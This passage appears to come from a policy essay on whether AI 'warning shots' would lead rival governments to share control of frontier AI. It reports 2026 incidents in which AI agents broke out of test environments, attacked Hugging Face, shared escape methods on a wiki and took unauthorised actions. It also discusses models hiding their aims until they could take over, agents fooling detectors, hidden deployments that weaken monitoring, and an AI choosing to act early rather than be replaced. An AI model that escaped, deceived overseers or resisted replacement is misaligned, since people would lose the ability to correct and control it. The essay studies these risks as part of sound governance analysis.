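UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next exchange for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying an early December report from the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Officials may have met privately, but no agreement from such a meeting has become public.

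An incident channel depends on practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. One missed meeting would not end the effort, but officials may hesitate to trust a channel during an emergency if they have never used it.

### How much the break-ins caused

Some of the responses had little to do with the break-ins. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The military understanding had a precedent in 2024. Xi's visit, which also produced trade agreements, set the timing of the US–China announcement.

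The evidence is better for the channel's purpose. Before the summit, Bessent listed uncontrolled behaviour by agents among the risks the two sides had discussed, together with cyberattacks by non-government groups. Hawley's inquiry was about the Hugging Face breach, and the ten House members cited the escapes. Sanders's office used the incidents to justify his bill, but they may have been just a convenient justification. In 2025, well before the break-ins, Sanders had called for a halt to building data centres, and he would probably have sought strict limits on AI even if the break-ins had not happened.

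Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for slower frontier AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. In the same weeks, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders's bill. Models continued to become more capable during this period.

Subtracting these influences would not isolate the effect of the break-ins. If the break-ins helped persuade Amodei and Altman to speak out, some of the effect of their statements is due to the break-ins. Rising capability made the break-ins possible, but it could also have alarmed executives and officials without them. If it did, attributing every response to the break-ins would overstate their effect. No country heard the same warnings and saw the same progress without knowing about the break-ins,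 so there is no comparison that would separate the causes.

At a discussion in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the American executives' call to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Yet the panellists saw room for cooperation through the new dialogue and incident channel. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of AI accidents. The incidents may therefore have helped reporting in a way that general appeals for restraint did not, but the evidence is slight because a few experts on a panel cannot speak for the Chinese government.

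### Testing errors or a turning point?

On one reading, companies and governments treated the break-ins as testing errors. OpenAI first described the breach as a "security incident during model evaluation" in its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The company's plan included stronger network protection, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and better incident handling. These repairs make the problem look specific to one company. Trump's preference for voluntary measures fits this reading well.

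CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation of the test environment would not correct the models' aims, and the company's plan also covered changes to how it trains models.

The other reading is that the break-ins led within months to steps that years of argument had not produced. Before July, the US and China had no public arrangement for reporting AI incidents. By October the two governments had promised one, a proposed ban on superintelligence was before Congress, and the heads of leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. The incidents behind these steps caused almost no physical harm. If such small shocks can move rivals even part of the way toward sharing control, that counts against the dilemma's first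 two premises.

The second reading is right about notification, at least as an aim, but the first is closer to the truth about control of frontier development. A promise to report accidents leaves both governments free to build whatever they like, and the new chip rules showed that Washington still meant to limit what China could build. Evidently, either it takes a larger incident to make governments share control of frontier AI, or they need longer to respond. Only five months have passed, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted eight years after Chernobyl.

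The break-ins also do not show how much worse an incident would have to be before rival governments agreed to limits on AI. Nobody died, no state suffered serious damage, and none of the known victims was Chinese. Leaders never had to decide whether to trust a rival's explanation while their own hospitals or power stations were failing. A deadly attack might frighten both governments into accepting limits that they refused in 2026, or it might convince each that the other had caused it.

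After further moderate incidents, states might build on the channel, as they built on voluntary guidelines to write the conventions after Chernobyl. That would take time, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that much remains. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

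## Whether a persuasive disaster would come before control is lost

Cotra's doubt about further warnings concerned AI agents like those of 2026. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue more generally that the system people have most reason to fear would give no warning at all. Their argument, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is roughly as follows.

1. An AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could notice and stop. Its first visible attack would come when nobody could resist it.
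2. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system.
3. As their bioweapon example shows, AI companies can blame such a disaster on misuse or on the AI's stupidity. It may then speed up work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) instead of stopping it.

If this is right, an attack by a superintelligence is above the upper limit, and the excuses available after smaller disasters raise the trigger threshold.

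Soares and Yudkowsky also deny that danger grows in proportion to intelligence. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, they write, just as primates evolving into humans did not get part of the way to the moon. They conclude that AI systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming while still too weak to be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack counts against this conclusion, since it alarmed many people and OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

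The claim that companies will turn a disaster to their advantage is the least certain part of the argument, and Soares and Yudkowsky partly concede this. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already feared superintelligence might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban it, but officials who already wanted to outpace a rival could use the same disaster to justify moving faster. In *People will try to make ASI*, the blogger awestover expects most signs of danger to prompt this second reaction, on the reasoning that if AI is that dangerous, "we" had better get it before anyone worse does.

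### Why weaker systems might fail first

The alignment researcher Boaz Barak thinks that Soares and Yudkowsky draw too sharp a line between present AI and superintelligence. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he expects capabilities to keep growing exponentially but without a sudden jump, and faster in some areas than in others. An AI might match a top human hacker, then a top hacking team, then the best government agency, while remaining mediocre at other work. A takeover would need several such abilities, as well as a willingness to resist correction and act in secret.

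Barak argues that an AI catastrophe could arrive without warning only if successive generations of models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks this is very unlikely and expects failures of growing size "way before" AI could kill everyone. He allows that people might explain away each failure, in which case humanity would have missed all of its many chances.

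Paul Christiano expected early signs of what AI can do, as he explained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and training weeds out any system that holds back. So before an AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen earlier ones do something slightly less impressive. Christiano still did not expect a "fire alarm" that would produce a consensus about the danger, and he thought a catastrophe could well take the form of an abrupt coup.

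Much of this disagreement is about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from below human ability to far above it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate, and they have time to test AI systems slightly weaker than humans and to involve governments. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Collier complains that they rely on a fast takeoff and hardly defend it. She points out that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

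### When slow progress is not enough

Yudkowsky's reply to Collier is stronger than she acknowledges. A commenter on Barak's essay distinguishes between a safe situation, where people can observe a failure and learn from it, and a deadly one, where the failure kills the observers. Even if AI moves from one to the other in small steps, people must still rely on lessons from the safe situation when they enter the deadly one.

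Another participant supposes that AI systems become able to hide their aims reliably at capability level X, and able to take over at a higher level, Y. People can catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their safety methods have to work all the way to Y. If progress from X to Y takes six years, people see failures, then six years of good behaviour, then a takeover. A slower takeoff lengthens the quiet period, which a government could easily mistake for success.

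| | Systems learn to hide their aims only shortly before they could take over | Systems learn to hide their aims long before they could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Years of increasingly serious visible failures | Minor early failures, then years of apparent safety |
| Fast takeoff | Serious visible failures, with perhaps months to respond | Few failures, and little time between the last of them and a takeover |

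Governments would get both a serious warning and the time to act on it only if takeoff is slow and deception emerges late. Barak's case depends on both conditions, but his argument about continuous progress supports a slow takeoff much better than it supports late deception.

Christiano's point about training does not settle the matter either, because it applies only to systems hiding their abilities. A system can do its best work and still hide aims that its developers do not share. Christiano himself accepts that, at some level of capability, AI systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence.

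An AI might also have a reason to act early. If it has a 10 per cent chance of taking over now, and expects its developer to replace it within months with a system that has different aims, it may do better to try than to wait. The attempt would probably fail and give people a warning. But if the AI expects later systems to share its aims, waiting is the better plan. Barak doubts that a model would identify with its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they were working at the same time on the same kind of task, and that kind of cooperation is much easier than cooperation across generations.

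Developers can also remove early warnings by accident. awestover describes a company with a detector that lights up when its AI looks unsafe. Since the company has spent a fortune on the AI, it keeps training until the light turns off, which may only teach the AI to fool the detector.

The incidents of 2026 offer some support to each side. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, turning it into a board for sharing answers and ways out of their test environments. Independent researchers made this public only in September. Even the Hugging Face attack did not set off OpenAI's alarm. Other, uninvolved agents found keys that the attackers had left in a shared store, used them to break into one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and triggered the alarm on 19 July. So weaker systems did fail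 first, as Barak would expect, but people noticed late and partly by luck. Agents that focused on deceiving people rather than an automatic scorer might have stayed hidden longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current misbehaviour is an early sign of the kind that could contribute to loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge. It adds that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent.

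### Harm and loss of control can come apart

A disaster can kill a great many people without anyone losing control of an AI. If terrorists used a chatbot's advice to release an engineered virus, the chatbot would have done what its users asked, and its developer could still switch it off. The same is true of an AI that helps criminals shut down hospitals. An escaped system, by contrast, might at first harm nobody, even though its developers may already have lost almost all control of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims during training. By the time they discover the pretence, it may have copied itself many times and compromised other systems.

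These events would persuade governments of different things. A deadly virus made with AI help would be a strong argument for keeping capable models away from dangerous people. Governments would probably want checks on customers, limits on models that anyone can download, tighter control of laboratory supplies and faster vaccines. Washington and Beijing might even agree on common standards, since a pandemic would threaten both. But governments would conclude that fewer people should hold powerful AI, and each would probably consider itself a suitable holder. It could tighten security at its national laboratories and keep developing frontier AI there.

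Misuse could still lead to an agreement that also covers loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, and points out that a halt would reduce several dangers at once. A government worried only about bioweapons or mass unemployment might therefore support it. The difficulty would come when a rival later offered better security as a substitute for stopping.

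An escape is the better argument for sharing control, because an AI that obeys nobody threatens every government and gives none of them an advantage. But it attracts less attention. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described the danger as more capable attacks on utilities, hospitals and banks. That same week, Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, then signed a non-binding call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. Many people had evidently concluded that computers needed better protection, which was correct but did little to address the agents' behaviour.

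Some officials did see the problem at first hand. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber test, AI agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. 80,000 Hours also cites a September poll in which half of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Loss of control can worry people before it has hurt anyone, though such concern is far from enough to produce a treaty.

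An AI that killed people, visibly resisted shutdown and then lost would probably persuade governments of more than deaths or resistance alone would. It would have to be strong enough to fight back but too weak to win, or too foolish to wait until it could. Soares and Yudkowsky can imagine a useful event of this kind, in which an AI nearly escapes from a careful international coalition and the coalition learns from the near miss. But in that scenario, states have joined forces before the warning comes.

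An escape might also go unnoticed for some time. In August, Cotra thought that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company. The agents in it could then bring in later models and weaken the company's monitoring. Agents able to do this might not do it, but if they did, governments might have no public event to react to until the agents were hard to remove.

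### Russell's two transitions

Stuart Russell describes two points that governments could pass on the way to catastrophe. The later one, which he calls the loss-of-control transition, comes when an AI is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. The earlier one, as Gardels quotes him, comes when there is too little time left before that loss of control to solve the control problem. Russell thinks the earlier point is much harder to perceive, which makes sense because nothing visibly fails when it is passed.

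If control will be lost in five years and researchers need eight years to learn how to control such a system, the earlier transition has already happened. A year of ordinary work shortens both periods by a year, so the three-year shortfall remains. To remove it, people must delay dangerous AI by at least three years or speed up research on control.

People can still act after the earlier transition, so it is not the point of no return. But if states need two years to negotiate a halt and start enforcing it, and development continues meanwhile, even a very persuasive disaster would have to come at least two years before control is lost to prompt a halt in time. The upper limit therefore depends on timing as well as on the size of the harm.

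Russell says most of the people he talks to believe the earlier transition is behind us. This is weak evidence, because it rests on private conversations and nobody has measured L or S. S is especially hard to estimate because researchers do not know what a solution would look like. Gardels's headline goes further and says AI is already in the loss-of-control transition. Russell does say these transitions are not sharp, but developers can still shut down the systems they know about.

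### The argument against waiting

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that stopping AI development gets harder each year. If they are right, governments that wait for a disaster, which could come late, cannot assume they will be able to stop development whenever they need to. The agreement Scher and colleagues have drafted would mainly limit the computing power used to train AI, which inspectors can check because training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But researchers keep finding better algorithms, and on the historical trend Scher and colleagues cite, the number of calculations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year.

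The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations and leave training below 10²² unmonitored. If the calculations needed to train the same AI keep falling by a factor of three each year, an AI that takes 10²⁴ today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling an inspector. Governments that waited that long would need limits about 100 times lower to get the same protection, so they would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. If the trend went on long enough, ordinary home computers could train dangerous AI, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

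The draft would restrict research on algorithms to stop this decline, but it could not undo discoveries made before it took effect. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

Waiting has other drawbacks. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as a source of power may build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, states have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, and that requires more intrusive inspection. An AI that could do much of AI research itself might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for a limit on chips.

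The threefold figure is a past average, and the rate could slow. It also applies to a fixed level of ability. The most capable systems of any given year may still need huge data centres, so governments could probably slow the leading developers well into the future. But they would lose the means to stop everyone else from acquiring today's abilities, or next year's. Waiting might also bring some benefits, such as better devices for checking what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They give governments a reason to hurry but do not show that governments will act on it.

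### A timing example

Governments adopted the conventions on nuclear accidents 5 months after Chernobyl. World Health Organization members took about 41 months to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, from December 2021 to May 2025. One way to compare these periods with the speed of AI progress is to use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 in 5 months and about 1,200 in 41 months.

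If the AI could start with tasks that take a person a 40-hour working week, it would be doing tasks of about 95 hours by the time governments finished an agreement as quickly as they did the Chernobyl conventions. If negotiations took as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement, it would be doing tasks that take a person about 24 years by the time they ended. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last 41 months or what a 24-year task would consist of.

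| Time for the horizon to double | Growth in 5 months | Growth in 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2.6-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 4 months | 2.4-fold | 1,200-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 110-fold |

If states agree quickly, AI will be much the same whichever row is right, but after a long negotiation the rows differ by a factor of more than 20. Negotiators who start from a text that others have drafted can therefore be fairly confident about what they are regulating, while those who start from nothing may sign rules for systems that no longer matter. The two periods are also measured from different points, since Chernobyl's begins with the accident and the Pandemic Agreement's begins with the negotiations. Starting from the COVID-19 outbreak would add about two years, or another factor of 64 at the four-month rate. But a disaster might itself slow AI down, as the Hugging Face attack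 did by leading OpenAI to pause some of its training.

### How fast AI is improving

The six-month row matches Barak's rough figure from 2025, but newer estimates give a shorter doubling time. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

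These figures describe some kinds of work much better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that AI has improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward it. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

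AI may be progressing more slowly still on ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real tasks are messier than METR's and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the METR trend would predict. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time to establish a trend, but his evidence is a good reason not to treat the 1,200-fold figure as a measure of growth in what AI can do in the world.

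METR spent from August to October at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

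If AI speeds up AI research, and better AI then speeds it up further, takeoff could start slowly and still become fast. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. A doubled pace is well short of the sudden jump that Collier accuses Soares and Yudkowsky of assuming, but it gives governments less time to notice a failure, argue about it and respond. Zvi adds that the acceleration is clear only when one counts models that Anthropic has not released, so a government that watches only public models would see it late.

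Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment. In Russell's terms, S would shrink along with L. Anthropic may now be close to that doubling, but METR's failed experiment with AI-designed tests is discouraging, because people rely partly on good tests to find out that a system is dangerous. The experiment covered only one kind of task, and the next models may do better at it. For now, AI seems to be helping more with building capable systems than with recognising when they have become unsafe.

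## What governments could still do after a severe catastrophe

A persuasive disaster that came well before people lost control of AI would still lead nowhere if it left governments unable to negotiate an agreement or carry it out. To share control of frontier AI, each rival state would need six things:

- an authority that other states recognise and that can commit its own, so that officials and soldiers follow what it signs
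- secure communications with its own agencies and with its rivals
- technical staff who understand frontier AI well enough to say what went wrong and what to restrict
- knowledge of where the advanced chips are
- working diplomacy
- inspectors, and some means of enforcing the agreement

Warning a rival about an accident requires little more than a leader, a telephone and someone who knows what happened. Joint control requires all six, so a damaged state might still manage the early steps towards pooling even if it could not manage joint control. Some of the six are weak even before a disaster. For example, no government has published a complete record of where advanced chips are, and some chips are smuggled.

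### Three catastrophes compared

Suppose a pandemic kills 5 per cent of the world's people, about 400 million. In a second case, most of the United States and China lose electricity and networks for three months. In a third, an AI system has copied itself onto computers in many countries and nobody can remove it, though it has killed few people so far. The entries below are rough judgements about how each case would affect the six functions.

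| Function | Pandemic | Loss of power and networks | AI spread beyond its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised authority | Survives | Survives in the capital, weaker elsewhere | Survives, but may act on false information |
| Secure communications | Little damage | Only military and satellite links | Nobody can be sure who is listening or speaking |
| Technical staff | Mostly alive, but busy with the emergency | Scattered and hard to reach | Unharmed but too few |
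| Knowledge of chips | Goes out of date | Records are hard to reach | Records are unreliable, and the AI may not need advanced chips |
| Diplomacy | Slower | Very slow | Possible in person |
| Inspection and enforcement | Travel largely stops | Stops | Far more machines to check |

Deaths from the pandemic would not by themselves stop a government from functioning. An office of 100 people would lose about five, and 18 officials stand in line to succeed an American president. The greater danger, according to the 2026 essay that listed eight conditions for a warning shot, is that the pandemic would exhaust governments while frontier development continued. The essay also predicts that governments would use AI against the disease, which would give them a reason to speed up its development. Governments might never learn that AI had helped create the disease, since the origin of the 1918 influenza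 is still unknown.

The essay does not measure either effect, but a data centre runs with a small staff and AI researchers can work from home, whereas inspectors have to travel. In March 2020 the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their nuclear arms treaty, because of COVID-19, and inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A long pandemic would probably slow frontier development too, because chip factories need thousands of workers and supplies from many countries. But developers could keep using the chips they already had.

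A long power failure would stop most data centres and ministries, because backup generators usually hold only a few days' fuel. Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, suggests how a government would fare. The storm cut off about 95 per cent of mobile phone sites and left some homes without electricity for almost 11 months. The governor stayed in office throughout, but for most of that time the official death toll was 64, until a study by George Washington University led the government to raise it to 2,975. A government that cannot count deaths accurately after a disaster is also unlikely to know where its AI chips are.

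If an AI had spread, officials, buildings and power stations would survive, and the damage would mostly be to trust. A leader might not know whether a message that appeared to come from Beijing was real, or whether a report on the AI's location was accurate. The two sides could still meet in person, which is slow but hard to fake.

### What officials found missing in exercises

Crisis exercises offer some evidence about these functions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their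 own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players could not settle on a response until they knew who was responsible, because the best options ruled each other out. They wanted to mobilise against further Chinese action around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks if an AI had done it. All four groups wished they already had a working back channel to Beijing. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and many noted that most people who understand AI work for companies. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications.

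Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises show what Americans would miss but not how Beijing would respond. The scenario's designers also decided how far the AI had spread, which made some of the players' pessimism inevitable.

A milder scenario exposed similar gaps in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, state-funded AI model for large numbers of cyberattacks. Officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. International negotiations were too slow to help. Technical knowledge and diplomacy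 both fell short, even though the crisis had not damaged either.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, headed one section of its report on a meeting in Athens "Response capacity exists on paper only". Barnett and Scher, who want governments to build an Off Switch, still list what a suitable emergency plan would be among roughly 400 questions for research.

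### Emergency measures that do harm

Stopping an AI that had spread could itself be a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the possible measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than about one data centre. The next restrict networks and computing across regions, and could cause severe shortages within days because supply chains depend on both. The most drastic shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, governments should use a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

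Officials would also have to allow for uncertainty. Suppose they fear that an AI will kill a billion people. Suppose also that a shutdown would prevent this half the time but would itself kill 50 million. Shutting down would then save lives on average only if their fear had more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If stockpiles of food, medicine and spare power equipment reduced deaths from the shutdown to 10 million, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. These stockpiles would let a government act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, but it would also act on more false alarms.

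Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States might take alone and quickly: a worldwide internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue system. He judged none of them reliable. The first two would enormously damage society, the pulses might provoke a nuclear war, and the specialised AI might itself escape control. He concluded that governments need to plan together before a crisis.

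Such measures would destroy several of the functions that pooling control of AI needs. A government that cuts its networks to contain an AI also cuts most of its lines to rivals and inspectors. It might have to leave them cut for some time, because Gruetzemacher warns that a system that is contained but not eliminated could return when the networks are restored. And no country could deal with a widely spread system alone unless it was prepared to violate other countries' sovereignty.

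Recovery could be harder still if a country had come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that such dependence makes switching AI off disruptive, even where officials keep the legal right to do it. Banks and other firms often name human staff as their fallback, but *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls that fallback fictional if the firm no longer employs people who can do the work, or never has them practise it. After a pandemic or a blackout, a government might need AI to route food, run hospitals and repair the grid. The companies supplying it would then be in a strong position to resist control, as would any official who said that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

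### How states have survived wars, disasters and epidemics

Past catastrophes give less reason to fear government collapse than these scenarios suggest. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Edward III's government cancelled a parliament because of the plague, but in June 1349, while the disease was still spreading, it issued a law to hold down wages. Seven years later an English army captured the king of France at Poitiers.

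The influenza that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population. During that pandemic, governments met in Paris and drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations, which was the most ambitious international organisation anyone had tried to create. President Woodrow Wilson caught influenza while negotiating there. This is the best evidence against the claim that a pandemic would leave governments too exhausted for diplomacy. But the delegates had come to Paris because of the First World War, so the example does not show that governments can notice a second danger while dealing with the first.

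Economies can also recover from heavy damage, given time. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler (1977) found in *The Costs of Major Wars* that countries defeated in the world wars returned to the output their earlier growth would have predicted within 15 to 20 years. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* that most Japanese cities regained their place in the ranking of cities by size within about 15 years of the Allied bombing in the Second World War. These results are encouraging for humanity's survival, but frontier AI could change radically in much less time. Output and population are also poor measures of whether a government can staff an inspectorate.

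A catastrophe can kill a much larger share of specialists than of the population as a whole. David Evans, Markus Goldstein and Anna Popova (2015) calculated in *The Lancet Global Health* that Ebola killed about 0.11 per cent of Liberia's people but 8 per cent of its doctors, nurses and midwives. These health workers died because they treated the sick. AI specialists would not face that risk in a pandemic, but there are far fewer of them than nurses and they work in a handful of cities, so a local disaster could remove many of them at once.

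The earthquake of January 2010 destroyed almost every ministry building in Haiti's capital and, by a common estimate, killed about a sixth of the government's workforce. Within about three months, Haiti agreed to plan its reconstruction through a commission in which half the members were foreign. A badly damaged state can evidently still share authority, and may do so quickly. But Haiti shared authority with the donors it relied on, and by the end of the year the Haitian members were complaining that the commission ignored them.

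Haiti, Liberia and Puerto Rico all received help from places the disaster had not hit. A catastrophe that struck every major state might leave nobody able to send help.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

The European Coal and Steel Community is the clearest case of former enemies pooling strategic industries after vast destruction. Germany and France had fought three wars in 70 years, and the last had killed perhaps 40 million people in Europe. Both countries' arms production depended on coal and steel.

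After 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and restricted its heavy industry. In April 1949 they set up an International Authority for the Ruhr to limit production in Germany's main coal and steel region, according to 20th Century Wars. West Germans objected to the controls and wanted France to return the Saarland, a coal-producing region it controlled, as Carleton University's *The European Coal and Steel Community* explains. France, however, worried that under the United States' plan to restore a largely independent West Germany, German steelmakers could use their hold on Ruhr coal to drive French competitors out of business.

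On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that a High Authority above the national governments should run the French and West German coal and steel industries. The plan came from the office of Jean Monnet, who directed France's economic planning. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, describes the plan's aims as preventing German remilitarisation, avoiding a glut of steel and tying West Germany to the West. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, welcomed the plan at once because it let his country enter as an equal.

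The talks involved hard bargaining. Monnet wanted the large Ruhr companies broken up first and asked John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, to press the Germans to agree. The largest steel company, Vereinigte Stahlwerke, was to be split into 13 firms. Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* credits McCloy's adviser Robert Bowie with a crucial part in the compromise. France had to accept a ban on its own cartels in return for the same ban on German ones, and both countries gave up their claims to control the Ruhr.

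France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty on 18 April 1951, and the High Authority began work in August 1952. Its nine members took no instructions from governments, and it could fine companies and tax production. VQR notes that the rule of unanimity had paralyzed earlier organisations, but no government could veto the High Authority's ordinary decisions.

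This pooling was limited because the High Authority needed the consent of national ministers for some of its strongest measures. When Europe had too much coal in 1959, the Authority asked to restrict production and imports, and the ministers refused.

### Defeat, occupation, aid and five years

All six founding members of the European Coal and Steel Community had been defeated or occupied in the Second World War. Britain had not, and it refused to join, though partly because its Labour government had just nationalised the coal mines and did not want to hand them to a foreign body. Norway and Denmark had been occupied but also stayed out. Still, the pattern suggests that people whose state had recently failed to protect them found it easier to give up some of its authority.

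Schuman made his proposal five years and a day after Germany's surrender, and much of the delay arose because Germany lacked the first of the six functions. In June 1945 the Allies declared that Germany had no central government able to accept responsibility for the country, and took over its authority. West Germany had no chancellor until September 1949. Schuman proposed pooling less than eight months later, fairly soon after West Germany had someone who could agree to it.

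The timing also depended partly on Germany's recovery. By 1950 West German industry had roughly regained its pre-war output, and its renewed strength alarmed France. A devastated Germany had given the French little reason to offer equality. If states responded the same way to an AI catastrophe, they would pool control only once they had rebuilt enough to threaten each other. During a five-year delay, the length of tasks an AI could complete would double 15 times at the four-month doubling rate used earlier.

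The United States could wait, pay and apply pressure because the war had left its territory almost undamaged. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, and its troops made a German revival less frightening to France. It also governed part of Germany, so McCloy could insist on breaking up the Ruhr companies.

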